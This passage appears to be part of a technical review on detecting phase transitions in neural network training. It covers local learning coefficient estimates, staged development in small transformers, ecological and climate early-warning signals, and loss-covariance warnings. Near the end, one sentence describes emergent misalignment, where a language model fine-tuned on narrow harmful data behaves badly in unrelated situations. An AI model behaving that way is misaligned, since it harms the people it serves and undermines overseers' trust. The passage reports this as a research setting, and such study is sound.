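Suppose the complex state's loss is 0.01 lower than the simple state's and its LLC is 10 higher. The complex state becomes preferable when $0.01\,n$ exceeds $10 \log n$, near $n = 9{,}100$. At 5,000 examples, the simple state is still more probable by a factor of about $e^{35}$, while at 15,000 the complex state is more probable by a factor of about $e^{54}$. The probability of the complex state rises from 1% to 99% as $n$ increases by about 1,000. The formula omits terms that hardly depend on $n$. If these terms favoured the simple state by 10, the switch would move to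 about $n = 10{,}200$.

This transition is discontinuous because a separate state becomes the preferred one, and the loss and LLC of the preferred state both jump. This is why researchers look for jumps in the LLC during training.

However, a discontinuous transition does not always change the LLC. If weight decay counts as part of the loss, both states of the three-weight chain have an LLC of 3/2, because the loss rises quadratically in all three directions around each state. The continuous transition in the two-weight chain does affect the LLC, which is 1 on either side of the transition but 3/4 exactly at it, where the loss becomes quartic in one direction.

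### Polygons in a toy model

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied the Bayesian switch and ordinary training in the same small network. The network receives six numbers, only one of them nonzero, compresses them into two, and is trained to reconstruct the original six. It represents each of the six inputs by an arrow in a plane. At many of the points where the gradient is zero, the arrows in use point to the corners of a regular polygon.

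| Solution | LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, sixth input unused | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon with a positive bias on the unused input | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

Moving from the plain pentagon to the hexagon fixes three more parameters (the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and its bias), so the LLC rises by 3/2. The two terms of the free energy predict a switch at about 450 examples, or about 1,000 if the loss includes the factor of one half in the paper's probability model. The omitted terms also matter with so few examples. Chen and colleagues sampled from the Bayesian distribution and confirmed that the main predicted transition occurs.

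Chen and colleagues then trained the network by stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on random batches). The loss alternated between plateaus and sudden drops, and the estimated LLC jumped at each drop. They call this pattern "opposing staircases" and propose that a Bayesian transition underlies each drop.

Stochastic gradient descent need not follow the Bayesian switch. The switch happens as the number of examples grows, whereas an ordinary run uses a fixed dataset and only the number of steps grows. With a dataset far above the critical size, Bayesian learning favors the hexagon, but a training run may still have to pass the pentagon first. Gradient descent depends on the slope at its current position, not on the volumes of distant regions. It can linger at the pentagon with the positive bias, even though that pentagon has the same LLC as the hexagon and a higher loss, so the two-term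 formula does not favor it over the hexagon at any $n$.

The condition for the proposed link is also easy to meet. According to Murfet, one of the paper's authors, the only real requirement for a matching Bayesian transition, at least for large $n$, is that the new state has a higher LLC than the old one. Training has already lowered the loss, so almost any accompanying rise in the LLC would be enough. Such a rise would show that Bayesian learning switches between the two states at some amount of data, but not whether the training run crossed a barrier between them or escaped from a saddle point.

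### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues applied the estimator throughout the training of two transformers. One was a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression from examples in its input. Each input contained pairs of numbers that followed a hidden linear rule, and the model had to predict the next output.

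To divide a run into stages, they estimated the LLC at each checkpoint, smoothed the resulting curve and calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time. They placed a boundary wherever the curve was flat, which included peaks, troughs and brief pauses in a rise or fall. They looked for changes in the model that matched the stages only after setting these boundaries.

| Stage | Training steps | Main changes found |
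|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | Uses token positions and learns common short sequences |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token form |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| Language 5 | From 17,000 | None found |
| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the examples |
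| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| Regression 3 and 4 | 40,000–126,000 and 126,000–320,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many normalisation weights shrink to zero |
| Regression 5 | From 320,000 | None found |

Only the first two of the regression model's four boundaries are clearly visible in its loss curve, and none of the language model's boundaries is as clear as those two. Hoogland and colleagues also compared the regression model's LLC with the curvature of its loss, measured by the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian matrix. These measures showed only one of the four boundaries, and from about step 20,000 curvature fell while the LLC estimate was still rising.

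Hoogland and colleagues repeated both experiments with five seeds. The first four language stages appeared in every run, while the fifth split into two stages in three of the five runs. All five regression stages appeared in every run with little variation. The replications support the shape of the curves more than its interpretation, because the detailed analysis of behaviour covers only one run of each model. The researchers leave establishing a causal link between degeneracy and development to future work. In the 2025 journal version, "and" replaced "Drives" in the title.

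The LLC estimate fell during the third language stage and the third and fourth regression stages. A Bayesian switch caused by more data cannot explain these falls. If a new state has lower loss and lower LLC, it has the lower free energy under the two-term formula at every $n$, so no critical amount of data triggers a switch to it. Existing accounts of saddle escape do not explain the falls either, because they describe a network that becomes steadily more complex.

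#### Jumps, bends and timing

The estimate jumps in the toy model but mostly changes gradually in the transformers. The fourth language stage lasts as long as all the training before it, and the second regression stage lasts 39 times as long as the first. The boundaries between stages mark moments when the estimate is hardly changing, so they separate periods of change and don't locate a transition. Any smooth curve with a peak and a trough would produce such boundaries. Their number depends on how much the researchers smooth the curve, how far apart the checkpoints are, how flat the curve must be to count as a plateau, and whether the time axis is linear or logarithmic.

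The timing mostly suggests that the LLC changes at the same time as the model's internal structure. The LLC began to fall at step 6,500, about 2,000 steps before the stage in which in-context learning improved, but the heads that attend to the previous token began to form at the same time as the fall. The weights changed even earlier. During the second stage, the heads that would later form the induction circuit had already begun to use each other's output, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. Measuring this, however, requires knowing which heads to look at. In the regression model, the LLC boundary at the end of the first stage came slightly before the best prediction without examples.

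None of this shows how far ahead, if at all, a transition could be predicted. Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries by smoothing complete curves, so where each boundary falls depends partly on later checkpoints. A fair test would estimate the slope only from earlier data, fix an alarm threshold in advance and count false alarms. It would also take a lot of compute, since the estimates for the two-layer language model took around 200 hours on a single A100 GPU.

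### Away from a minimum

The LLC is defined at a local minimum, but most checkpoints have not reached one. The samples can then have a lower loss than the checkpoint, which can make the estimate negative even though a true LLC cannot be. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) works this out for a quadratic loss with one parameter. With $n\beta = \gamma = 100$ and a curvature of 1, the estimate at the minimum is 0.25, half the true value, because the localisation restricts the samples. The estimate is about zero at a distance of 0.08 from the minimum and −1.25 at a distance of 0.2. Raising $\gamma$ to 1,000 changes the last value to −0.30, so stronger localisation brings the estimate closer to zero but leaves it negative.

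The same problem affects a plateau near a saddle point. For a loss that is quadratic around the checkpoint, the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{a\mu_i}{a\mu_i + \gamma},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the curvature in direction $i$. A direction in which the loss curves downwards has a negative $\mu_i$ and reduces the estimate. Near the starting point of the two-weight chain without weight decay, the curvatures are 1 and −1 if the target is 1. With $a = 100$ and $\gamma = 200$, the estimate there is about −0.33. At the learned solution, the curvatures are 2 and 0, and the estimate is 0.25. The LLC estimate therefore rises sharply during a saddle escape in which no state gains or loses stability. An upward step in the curve cannot distinguish this case from a discontinuous transition.

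Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that theory does not yet explain why the estimator works away from minima. They obtained stable curves when localisation was strong enough, and suggest that the estimate may describe a different landscape in which the current weights are at a critical point. Stability alone does not show that the estimate is accurate, because strong localisation also makes a wrong estimate stable.

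### Whether relative changes are enough

For models whose true LLC is unknown, Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates from similar settings instead of relying on their absolute values. They trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum values. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with a lower estimated LLC and better test accuracy, even when the training loss had fallen to zero. A bias shared equally by every model would not affect these comparisons.

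The argument is weaker for checkpoints from a single run, because the bias can change during training. In the formula above with $a = \gamma$, if the curvature in one direction grows from 1 to 4, that direction's estimated contribution rises from 0.25 to 0.40, although its true contribution stays at 1/2. Distance from a minimum also changes between checkpoints. A researcher could re-estimate the whole curve with several temperatures and localisation strengths and keep only the turning points that appear each time.

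The temperature used in practice can be far from the theoretical setting. For language models, Hoogland and colleagues replaced the number of training examples in the standard formula with the batch size of 100, so $n\beta$ was about 22 instead of tens of thousands. This made sampling practical but made the estimate less sensitive to gentle curvature. They also reset the sampler's random seed at every checkpoint, which smoothed the curve of estimates without changing its overall shape.

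In theory, the LLC also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that enlarging the neighbourhood can never raise the LLC, because the most degenerate point inside it determines the value. The estimate might therefore change because the sampler can now reach a different part of the landscape.

### A model with a billion parameters

Ji and colleagues examined these problems in Pythia-1B, a model with one billion parameters. They tested how well it closes nested brackets and used interventions to identify 26 components (attention heads and blocks of neurons) that contribute to this ability. They compared the geometry of the loss around each of the model's 144 components with the effect of removing that component.

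Neither the usual sampler settings nor localisation strong enough to preserve the model's predictions gave a useful measurement of the local landscape. With the usual settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the predictions. With the stronger localisation, the samples depended almost entirely on the localisation rather than the loss.

Ji and colleagues therefore restricted the samples to a region where the predictions barely changed. The loss there was almost exactly quadratic, so its curvature largely determined the estimate, and they could calculate it at lower temperatures without sampling. The estimate grew about fifteenfold when they raised the product of the inverse temperature and the squared sampling radius from $10^4$ to $10^6$, rather than settling at a fixed value. Directions with progressively gentler curvature began to contribute,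 with no gap in curvature between constrained and free directions.

Changes in a component's total curvature between neighbouring checkpoints had a median partial rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing that component. Much of this association reflects a trend across the whole model, since the correlation was still 0.50 when Ji and colleagues replaced each component's removal effect with the median effect of all components. Both changes were measured over the same pairs of checkpoints, so the correlation shows that they occur together, but not that curvature gives advance warning. Pythia-1B also learned the task gradually and only in part, which makes it a poor test of whether geometry can be used to detect an abrupt change.

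The usual sampler may still be useful, because its LLC estimates can contain information about learning even when they are inaccurate. The estimates followed the model's growing ability to represent the distance to the last unclosed bracket, with a correlation of 0.46, while none of the strictly local measures did. Ji and colleagues attribute this signal to how the loss grows beyond its quadratic part.

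Ji and colleagues also cite applications of the LLC and related methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers. Those studies had no independently identified mechanism to compare their estimates with. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the estimator to agents that learn from rewards. It replaces the loss with regret, which is how far the agent's reward falls short of the best possible, and adapts the sampler's step size to each weight.

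### Measuring the response to different data

Singular learning theory also has its own quantity called a susceptibility. It measures how the sampled networks respond to a small shift in the data, whereas the physicist's susceptibility in the previous section measured a peak in fluctuations. Suppose that a fraction $h$ of the loss comes from a new dataset with loss $L'$, and let $\phi$ be any property of the network, such as the loss when only one attention head varies. Differentiating the average of $\phi$ over the samples gives

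$$\left.\frac{d\langle\phi\rangle}{dh}\right|_{h=0} = -n\beta\,\operatorname{Cov}(\phi,\, L' - L).$$

The covariance comes from samples drawn with the original data, so the researcher can calculate the response without retraining the network. Ji and colleagues cite several 2026 studies that apply such methods to language models, including one that uses them to interpret small models. Some of the warning signals discussed later are also built from covariances of losses.

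In principle, a susceptibility could grow before a continuous transition. If the loss around a single weight has curvature $\mu$ and the new data pull on that weight with unit force, the average weight responds by

$$\frac{n\beta}{n\beta\mu + \gamma}.$$

With $n\beta = 100$ and $\gamma = 1$, the response rises from about 1 to 9 as the curvature falls from 1 to 0.1, and reaches 100 when the curvature is zero. With $\gamma = 100$, it rises only from 0.5 to 0.9 and then to 1 over the same range, so strong localisation would hide most of the signal.

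Localisation also keeps the samples in the network's current state, so the LLC and the susceptibility can both stay the same when a separate state becomes better.

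## Early-warning signals in dynamical systems theory and their record

A system that is losing stability takes longer to recover from small disturbances. Since the early 2000s, ecologists and climate scientists have tried to use this slowdown to forecast collapses and other abrupt shifts. Researchers looking for warnings before abrupt learning use many of the same statistics, but training often violates the assumptions behind them.

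### From slow recovery to a statistic

Suppose that random disturbances keep pushing a system away from a stable state. If $x$ is its distance from that state and $k$ is the rate at which it returns, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -kx + \sigma\,\xi(t),$$

where $\xi$ is white noise (random pushes that are unrelated from one moment to the next) and $\sigma$ is its strength. The noise adds to the variance of $x$ at a constant rate $\sigma^2$. The return to the stable state reduces the variance at $2k$ times its current value. The two effects balance when

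$$\operatorname{Var}(x) = \frac{\sigma^2}{2k}.$$

Each disturbance fades as $e^{-kt}$, so the correlation between two measurements one unit of time apart, called the autocorrelation, is $e^{-k}$. As $k$ falls, disturbances fade more slowly, which is called critical slowing down. If $k$ falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance rises tenfold, from $0.5\sigma^2$ to $5\sigma^2$, and the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. When the state loses stability, $k$ reaches zero and the formula for the variance diverges.

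*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) lists slower recovery, higher autocorrelation and higher variance as the three symptoms. The most direct test is to disturb the system slightly and time its recovery. Nobody can do this to the climate, so researchers usually rely on natural fluctuations. They subtract any slow trend, compute the variance and autocorrelation in a moving window, and check whether both increase. Many measure the increase with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of values and is positive if the later value is usually higher.

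Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, argue that rising variance and rising autocorrelation are valid signals only when they occur together. The variance divided by the correlation time $1/k$ is $\sigma^2/2$, which doesn't depend on $k$, so both must rise together if the noise has constant strength. A rise in variance alone suggests stronger noise. Autocorrelation could rise alone only if the noise weakened just enough to cancel the effect of slower recovery on variance.

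Small changes in $k$ are hard to detect. If $k$ halves from 0.2 to 0.1, the variance doubles and the autocorrelation rises from 0.82 to 0.90. With 100 measurements before the change and 100 after, one per unit of time, the difference in autocorrelation is only about 1.2 times its standard error, and the difference in variance is only slightly clearer. A longer window reduces the standard errors, but $k$ may change within the window.

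Much of the slowdown can also come near the stability limit. In the three-weight chain, the recovery rate around the learned state falls from 1.97 at a weight decay of 0.2 to 0.79 at 0.397, 0.37 at 0.45, and 0.11 at 0.47, just before the limit.

Two other signals do not depend on slower recovery. Fluctuations can become lopsided as the edge of the stable region moves closer to the system's state on one side. If the noise is strong enough, the system can also flicker, jumping back and forth between two states before it settles in the new one.

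### Three ways to leave a stable state

Critical slowing down is a warning sign only of a gradual loss of stability. In this process, conditions change slowly and the system stays close to its stable state while $k$ falls, until that state disappears or becomes unstable.

Noise can also push a system out of a state that is not losing stability, if an unlikely series of disturbances carries it over the barrier. Conditions, and therefore $k$, stay the same beforehand, so there is no trend to detect. A single large external shock can have the same effect.

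In rate-induced tipping, the stable state never disappears, but it moves too fast for the system to follow. Let $y$ be the distance by which the system lags behind, and suppose that it moves back towards the stable state at a speed of $y(1-y)$. Beyond $y = 1$ this speed is negative, so the system moves further away. If the stable state itself moves at speed $r$, then

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = r - y(1-y).$$

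The return speed is never more than 0.25. At $r = 0.2$, the system follows with a constant lag of about 0.28. At $r = 0.3$, it passes $y = 1$ after about 10 time units and never catches up. If $r$ rises slowly, recovery from small disturbances slows as $r$ approaches 0.25, which gives some warning. There is no such gradual slowing beforehand if $r$ jumps straight to 0.3. Falmagne, Stephenson and Levin (2025), in *Interpretable Early Warnings using Machine Learning in an Online Game-experiment*, note that in such cases slowing may occur but come late.

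### Whether a discontinuous transition gives warning

Falmagne and colleagues write that theory does not predict critical slowing down before abrupt, first-order transitions, while Dylewsky (2022), in *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems*, writes that such transitions reliably show it in practice. Both statements can be true because they refer to different moments. As in the three-weight chain, recovery is still fast when the two states exchange rank, and it slows down only as the old state nears its stability limit. Dylewsky takes this explanation from a theoretical paper by Hagstrom and Levin (2021).

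The amount of warning therefore depends on how early noise pushes the system out. Ditlevsen and Johnsen simulated a system with two stable states, described by the potential

$$U(x) = \frac{x^4}{4} - \frac{x^2}{2} - \mu x .$$

In one simulation, $\mu$ rose steadily from 0 to the stability limit at 0.385 over 900 units of time, with weak noise ($\sigma = 0.1$). Variance and autocorrelation both increased before the jump, which came somewhat before $\mu$ reached the limit. In the other, $\mu$ stayed at 0 and the noise was stronger ($\sigma = 0.25$), and neither signal increased before the jump.

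The usual approximation for escape over a barrier shows how much warning to expect in each case, and in a third case that combines the rising $\mu$ with the stronger noise:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Control parameter $\mu$ | Recovery rate at the start | Recovery rate when half the runs have jumped | Increase in variance by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Rises to the limit | 2 | About 0.6 | More than threefold |
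| 0.25 | Rises to the limit | 2 | About 1.4 | About 40% |
| 0.25 | Stays at 0 | 2 | 2 | None |

With the stronger noise and a rising $\mu$, half the runs jump before $\mu$ is halfway to the limit. All three cases involve a jump between the same two kinds of state, but only the first gives a strong warning.

A large system can also change state before it reaches its stability limit, and usually does, because a small region can switch first and then spread, as a bubble does in overheated water. Most of Dylewsky's simulated first-order transitions happened this way. They still gave detectable warning, because signals can appear when a system approaches the limit without reaching it.

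Critical slowing down also occurs before continuous transitions, and Scheffer and colleagues point out that it can occur in a weaker form before a steep but smooth change. So even a correct warning is not evidence that the coming change will be discontinuous.

### Warnings that the measured quantity does not show

A system with many variables may slow down in only one direction, so whether the usual early-warning signals appear depends on which directions the system recovers in slowly and which quickly. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, show that these signals can be absent in fairly simple ecological models even when the collapse comes from a loss of stability.

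For example, suppose a measured quantity is the sum of a fast variable and one tenth of a slow variable, with independent noise of equal strength in both. If the recovery rate of the slow variable falls from 1 to 0.1 while that of the fast one stays at 1, the variance of the slow variable rises tenfold, but the variance of the measured quantity rises by only 9%. Boerlijst and colleagues conclude that a reliable forecast requires detailed knowledge of the approaching bifurcation (the point at which states appear, disappear or change stability), which researchers often gain only after the collapse.

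### The record in laboratories, ecosystems and the climate

The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers control the conditions. Scheffer and colleagues cite experiments with lasers and with the giant nerve fibres of squid that confirmed critical slowing down near a bifurcation. Dylewsky cites later laboratory and field experiments in which at least one signal appeared before a transition, including studies of population collapse and a whole ecosystem.

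Results from the past climate are more disputed. Scheffer and colleagues report an analysis in which autocorrelation increased significantly before all eight abrupt shifts studied, including the onset of glaciation in Antarctica about 34 million years ago. Ditlevsen and Johnsen reject this as evidence of approaching bifurcations because the variance apparently did not also increase.

Ditlevsen and Johnsen studied Dansgaard–Oeschger events, abrupt warmings during the last ice age, in a detailed ice core from Greenland. They aligned 17 events (25 according to a figure caption) by their starting times and calculated both signals for the period before the events. None of the events showed a significant increase in variance and autocorrelation. The waiting times between events also fit an exponential distribution, as they would if the chance of a jump were constant. They conclude that noise caused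 the events and that warning of similar ones in future may be "wishful thinking". However, Dylewsky cites a 2018 study by Boers that reports early-warning signals for these events.

Outside climate science, the signals have often been of limited use. Scheffer and colleagues describe a rise in the variance of brain activity minutes before an epileptic seizure, but say that predicting seizures far in advance remains very difficult. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues reached a largely negative conclusion about the signals' usefulness for real lakes in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023).

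*Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* reports that variability in financial markets rose before every known crash, but that seven other strong increases were false alarms. As the title indicates, the crashes did not show critical slowing down, so the rise in variability must have had another cause.

### Selection bias and false alarms

Most of these studies start from known transitions and look for signals before them. This can show how often a transition had a warning, but a forecaster needs to know how often a transition follows a warning. Confusing the two is called the prosecutor's fallacy, and Boettiger and Hastings (2012) warned that research on early-warning signals was prone to it.

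Suppose a signal appears before 80% of transitions and in 10% of periods without one. In a test with equal numbers of periods with and without a transition, 89% of alarms are correct. If only one period in a hundred ends in a transition, 7.5% of alarms are correct.

Studying only systems that are known to have undergone a transition can also produce a false warning signal. Consider many identical systems under constant conditions with the same level of noise. A few will jump to another state by chance, usually after several disturbances in the same direction. Data from these systems may therefore show a drift and larger fluctuations shortly before the jump, even though none of the systems was losing stability. Researchers can avoid mistaking this pattern for a warning by applying the same analysis to systems that did not jump.

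The usual statistics produce many errors even without this bias. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), a companion paper, finds that error rates can be severe even under favourable assumptions, and that an indicator based on a model of the system does better. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show early-warning signals but have no critical transitions. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (2026), a review, calls statistics from moving windows necessary but not sufficient, because other mechanisms can produce identical patterns.

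### Classifiers trained on simulated transitions

Real transitions are rare, but researchers can simulate as many as they like. Bury and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on simple simulated systems to detect approaching bifurcations and identify their type. According to Dylewsky, the network also worked on real climate data.

Dylewsky trained a similar classifier on the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each tend to align with their neighbours. Changing the temperature produces a continuous transition in this model, and reversing an external magnetic field produces a discontinuous one. The classifier received statistics such as variance and autocorrelation, computed over both time and space. On new Ising simulations, its accuracy in detecting whether a run was approaching a transition was 96% for discontinuous transitions and over 99% for continuous ones.

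This was a fairly easy test, because the runs without a transition always stayed far from one. Dylewsky then applied the classifiers to other systems and measured their AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random case with a transition higher than a random case without one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The best AUC was 0.94 for simulated desertification and 0.97 for simulated sea ice. For abrupt shifts in four large climate models, it ranged from 0.90 to below 0.5. Dylewsky suggests that many of those shifts did not come from a loss of stability, in which case the classifier would have nothing to detect. He also acknowledges that the training data contain far too many transitions, so the scores are meaningful only for systems already known to be at risk.

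Dylewsky, Kéfi and colleagues (2025), in *Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions*, tested transfer more systematically. They trained classifiers on three simulated systems, separately and in combination, and tested each on all three. The classifiers were accurate on systems they had trained on, but on new systems some were almost as accurate and others were no better than chance. Training on one vegetation model and testing on another worked much better than the reverse, perhaps because the signals were stronger in the second model. Warnings were useful up to about 200 simulation steps ahead on new systems, and much further ahead on familiar ones.

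The same classifiers also predicted whether an approaching transition would be abrupt or continuous, accurately for systems they had been trained on but inconsistently for others. Each system's data therefore contain information about the kind of transition, but the patterns the classifiers learn may be specific to that system. Classifying transitions in neural networks this way would require training examples that closely resemble those transitions.

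#### Predicting when, and predicting whether

Ordinary early-warning signals do not show when a transition will happen. Masuda (2024) adds in *Predicting Tipping Points in Complex Systems* that the standard signals do not always work well for networks of interacting parts. In *Early Predictor for the Onset of Critical Transitions in Networked Dynamical Systems*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to estimate, from only 20 successive measurements of each part, the value of the control parameter at which such a system will undergo a transition.

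| Simulated system | Kind of transition | Average error, as a share of the parameter's range |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillators that synchronise | Continuous | 2.2% |
| Vegetation under grazing | Discontinuous | 0.7% |
| Collapse of activity in a neural circuit | Discontinuous | 1.3% |

If the true values were spread evenly over the intervals in the test data, always guessing the midpoint would give average errors of about 18%, 10% and 12%. The predictor clearly does better. Liu and colleagues also trained it on simulated data, adjusted it with satellite data from two districts in Africa, and applied it to the boundary between forest and savannah in a third. The errors were 0.8% and 1.6%, but there were only two test areas, and the data followed differences in rainfall between places rather than changes at one place over time.

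Liu and colleagues' predictor estimates where a transition will occur if there is one. Every run they used contained a transition, so they did not test whether the predictor would give false alarms in systems that never undergo one.

Falmagne and colleagues tested forecasts on thousands of real transitions, and on many cases without one, from r/place, an online event in which millions of people coloured the pixels of a shared canvas. Groups made and defended drawings, and a transition occurred when a drawing suddenly changed. The researchers trained decision trees on 24 properties of each drawing, such as its variance, its number of users and how quickly damaged pixels recovered.

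Their method detected half of the transitions that were less than 20 minutes away, with a false positive rate of 3.7%. At that rate, checking an average drawing every five minutes would trigger about 11 false alarms a day. The method did much better than variance or autocorrelation alone, and it did almost as well on the 2023 event after training only on 2022 data. For 27% of transitions, however, its forecasts were no better than chance. The trees associated approaching transitions with slower recovery in some respects and slightly faster recovery in others.

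A sudden change to a drawing counted as a transition only if the drawing had been stable beforehand, so an early version of the method treated stability itself as a warning. Falmagne and colleagues corrected this by requiring the same stability in all the data. A forecast of grokking could make the same mistake, because a run counts as grokking only if a long plateau comes first.

### What carries over to gradient descent

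Close to a minimum, gradient descent behaves much like the noisy system at the start of this section. Let $w$ be the distance from the minimum in a direction with curvature $h$, let $\eta$ be the learning rate, and let $g_t$ be the random error in the gradient at step $t$, with variance $s^2$. Then

$$w_{t+1} = (1 - \eta h)\,w_t + \eta\, g_t .$$

The autocorrelation from one step to the next is $1 - \eta h$. Scheffer and colleagues give the general formula for the variance of such a process, which here becomes

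$$\operatorname{Var}(w) = \frac{\eta^2 s^2}{1-(1-\eta h)^2} \approx \frac{\eta s^2}{2h}.$$

A flatter loss therefore raises both signals, as the theory requires. But the learning rate affects them too:

| Learning rate $\eta$ | Curvature $h$ | Autocorrelation | Variance relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 9.5 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

A tenfold cut in the learning rate raises the autocorrelation exactly as much as a tenfold fall in curvature, but it brings the network no closer to losing stability. Many training runs gradually lower the learning rate, so their autocorrelation drifts towards 1 whether or not a transition is coming. The variance distinguishes the two causes because it falls when the learning rate is cut and rises when the curvature falls. Dividing the negative logarithm of the autocorrelation by $\eta$ also helps,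 since it estimates the recovery rate per unit of training time. This gives about 10.5, 1.0 and 10.0 for the three rows. The safest option is to keep the learning rate constant while measuring.

High variance alone could also mean that the learning rate is too large for the current curvature. When $\eta h$ exceeds 1, each step overshoots the minimum, and at $\eta h = 2$ training becomes unstable. With $\eta = 0.01$, the variance is the same at a curvature of 199 as at a curvature of 1, but the autocorrelation is $-0.99$ at 199 and $0.99$ at 1.

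The interval between measurements also matters. The autocorrelation between measurements $n$ steps apart is $(1-\eta h)^n$. If $\eta = 0.01$ and checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints reaches 0.5 only when the curvature $h$ has fallen to about 0.07. If the curvature fell from 10 to 0.1, recovery would slow a hundredfold, but the correlation would still be only 0.37.

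#### Noise that changes during training

The formulas for critical slowing down assume noise of constant strength, but the noise in gradient descent depends on the weights. This noise becomes very weak when a network fits every training example almost perfectly, because each example's gradient is then close to zero. During the plateau before grokking, variance could therefore fall even if the loss were becoming flatter.

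In linear regression with random errors in the training labels, the effect of curvature on the variance almost disappears. The variance of the gradient noise is proportional to the curvature, so $s^2 = ch$ for some constant $c$, and the variance of the weight is approximately

$$\frac{\eta\, c h}{2h} = \frac{\eta c}{2}.$$

Autocorrelation still rises from 0.90 to 0.99 as the curvature falls from 10 to 1 at $\eta = 0.01$, while variance stays nearly constant. A researcher following Ditlevsen and Johnsen's rule would dismiss this as a false signal, although recovery has slowed tenfold. The rule helps guard against false signals from changes in the learning rate, but it can miss real slowing if the noise changes at the same time. An experimenter would have to measure the gradient noise separately to apply the rule properly.

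#### Runs that are not near equilibrium

An ordinary training run also lacks the slowly changing external condition that the theory requires. The settings that do change, such as the learning rate, are mainly sources of error.

Most weights also drift throughout training, and drift produces autocorrelation by itself. If successive fluctuations are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 1, but the average moves steadily by 6 over the window, the measured autocorrelation is about 0.75. Subtracting a smooth trend removes this effect, but the result depends on the amount of smoothing. Dylewsky also warns that the smoothing must use only data from before the cut-off. Otherwise, the transition affects the earlier values and creates an apparent warning.

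A saddle escape violates the assumptions most clearly, because there is no recovery to slow down. The growing variance between runs is an early part of the escape, so it may still be useful for forecasting.

Experimenters can copy a network and disturb it, which climate scientists cannot do with the climate. They can make two copies of a checkpoint, slightly alter the weights of one, and continue training both on the same batches in the same order. Near a minimum with constant curvature, most of the batch noise cancels in the difference between the two copies, and the difference shrinks by a factor of $1 - \eta h$ per step. If a disturbance along the same direction fades more slowly at later checkpoints, with the learning rate unchanged, the network is losing stability in that direction. If the difference grows from the start, the network is probably leaving a saddle point.

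## Tests of early warning in small networks

Disturbing copies of a checkpoint tests stability directly, but it takes extra training. Most proposed warning signals for neural networks use quantities that need less computation to measure during an ordinary run, such as losses, gradients and weight updates. Many of these signals rise before a network groks. To be useful in a forecast, a signal must also not rise in runs that never generalise, and its timing must depend on when grokking will occur.

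### Losses that start to move together

A new ability usually affects many examples at once. Hennick and Corlouer, in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, therefore look for losses on different examples that begin to fluctuate together, which could happen while the average loss has hardly changed. The method uses a fixed set of $n$ probe examples. During training, the experimenter records the loss $\ell_i$ on each of them at regular intervals, keeps the latest $W$ recordings and computes the covariance of every pair:

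$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{t}\left(\ell_i(t)-\bar\ell_i\right)\left(\ell_j(t)-\bar\ell_j\right).$$

The eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ of this matrix give the variance of each independent pattern in which the losses move. Two numbers summarise them. The spectral heat capacity is the variance of the eigenvalues, and the participation ratio estimates how many patterns contribute:

$$\text{heat capacity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i(\lambda_i-\bar\lambda)^2, \qquad \text{participation ratio} = \frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

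With three probe examples, the values might look like this:

| Eigenvalues | Spectral heat capacity | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.62 | 1.15 |
| 28, 1, 1 | 162 | 1.15 |

In the top row, the three losses fluctuate independently. In the middle row, the total variance is the same, but nearly all of it comes from one shared pattern. The bottom row has the same pattern with ten times the variance, which multiplies the heat capacity by a hundred. The heat capacity can therefore rise because the losses move together more closely or because they fluctuate more.

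Hennick and Corlouer prove that critical slowing down makes the heat capacity an early warning of continuous transitions. As the loss flattens along one direction, fluctuations in that direction grow, and the losses on all the examples that depend on it rise and fall together. This reasoning does not apply to the point in a discontinuous transition where one state overtakes another as the preferred one.

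Hennick and Corlouer tested the signals on deep linear networks, induction heads, grokking and emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained further on narrow, harmful data starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Researchers already expected an abrupt change in all four settings. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* points out that Hennick and Corlouer don't report lead times or a false-alarm rate, or compare their signals with simpler ones.

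#### Other reasons for a rise

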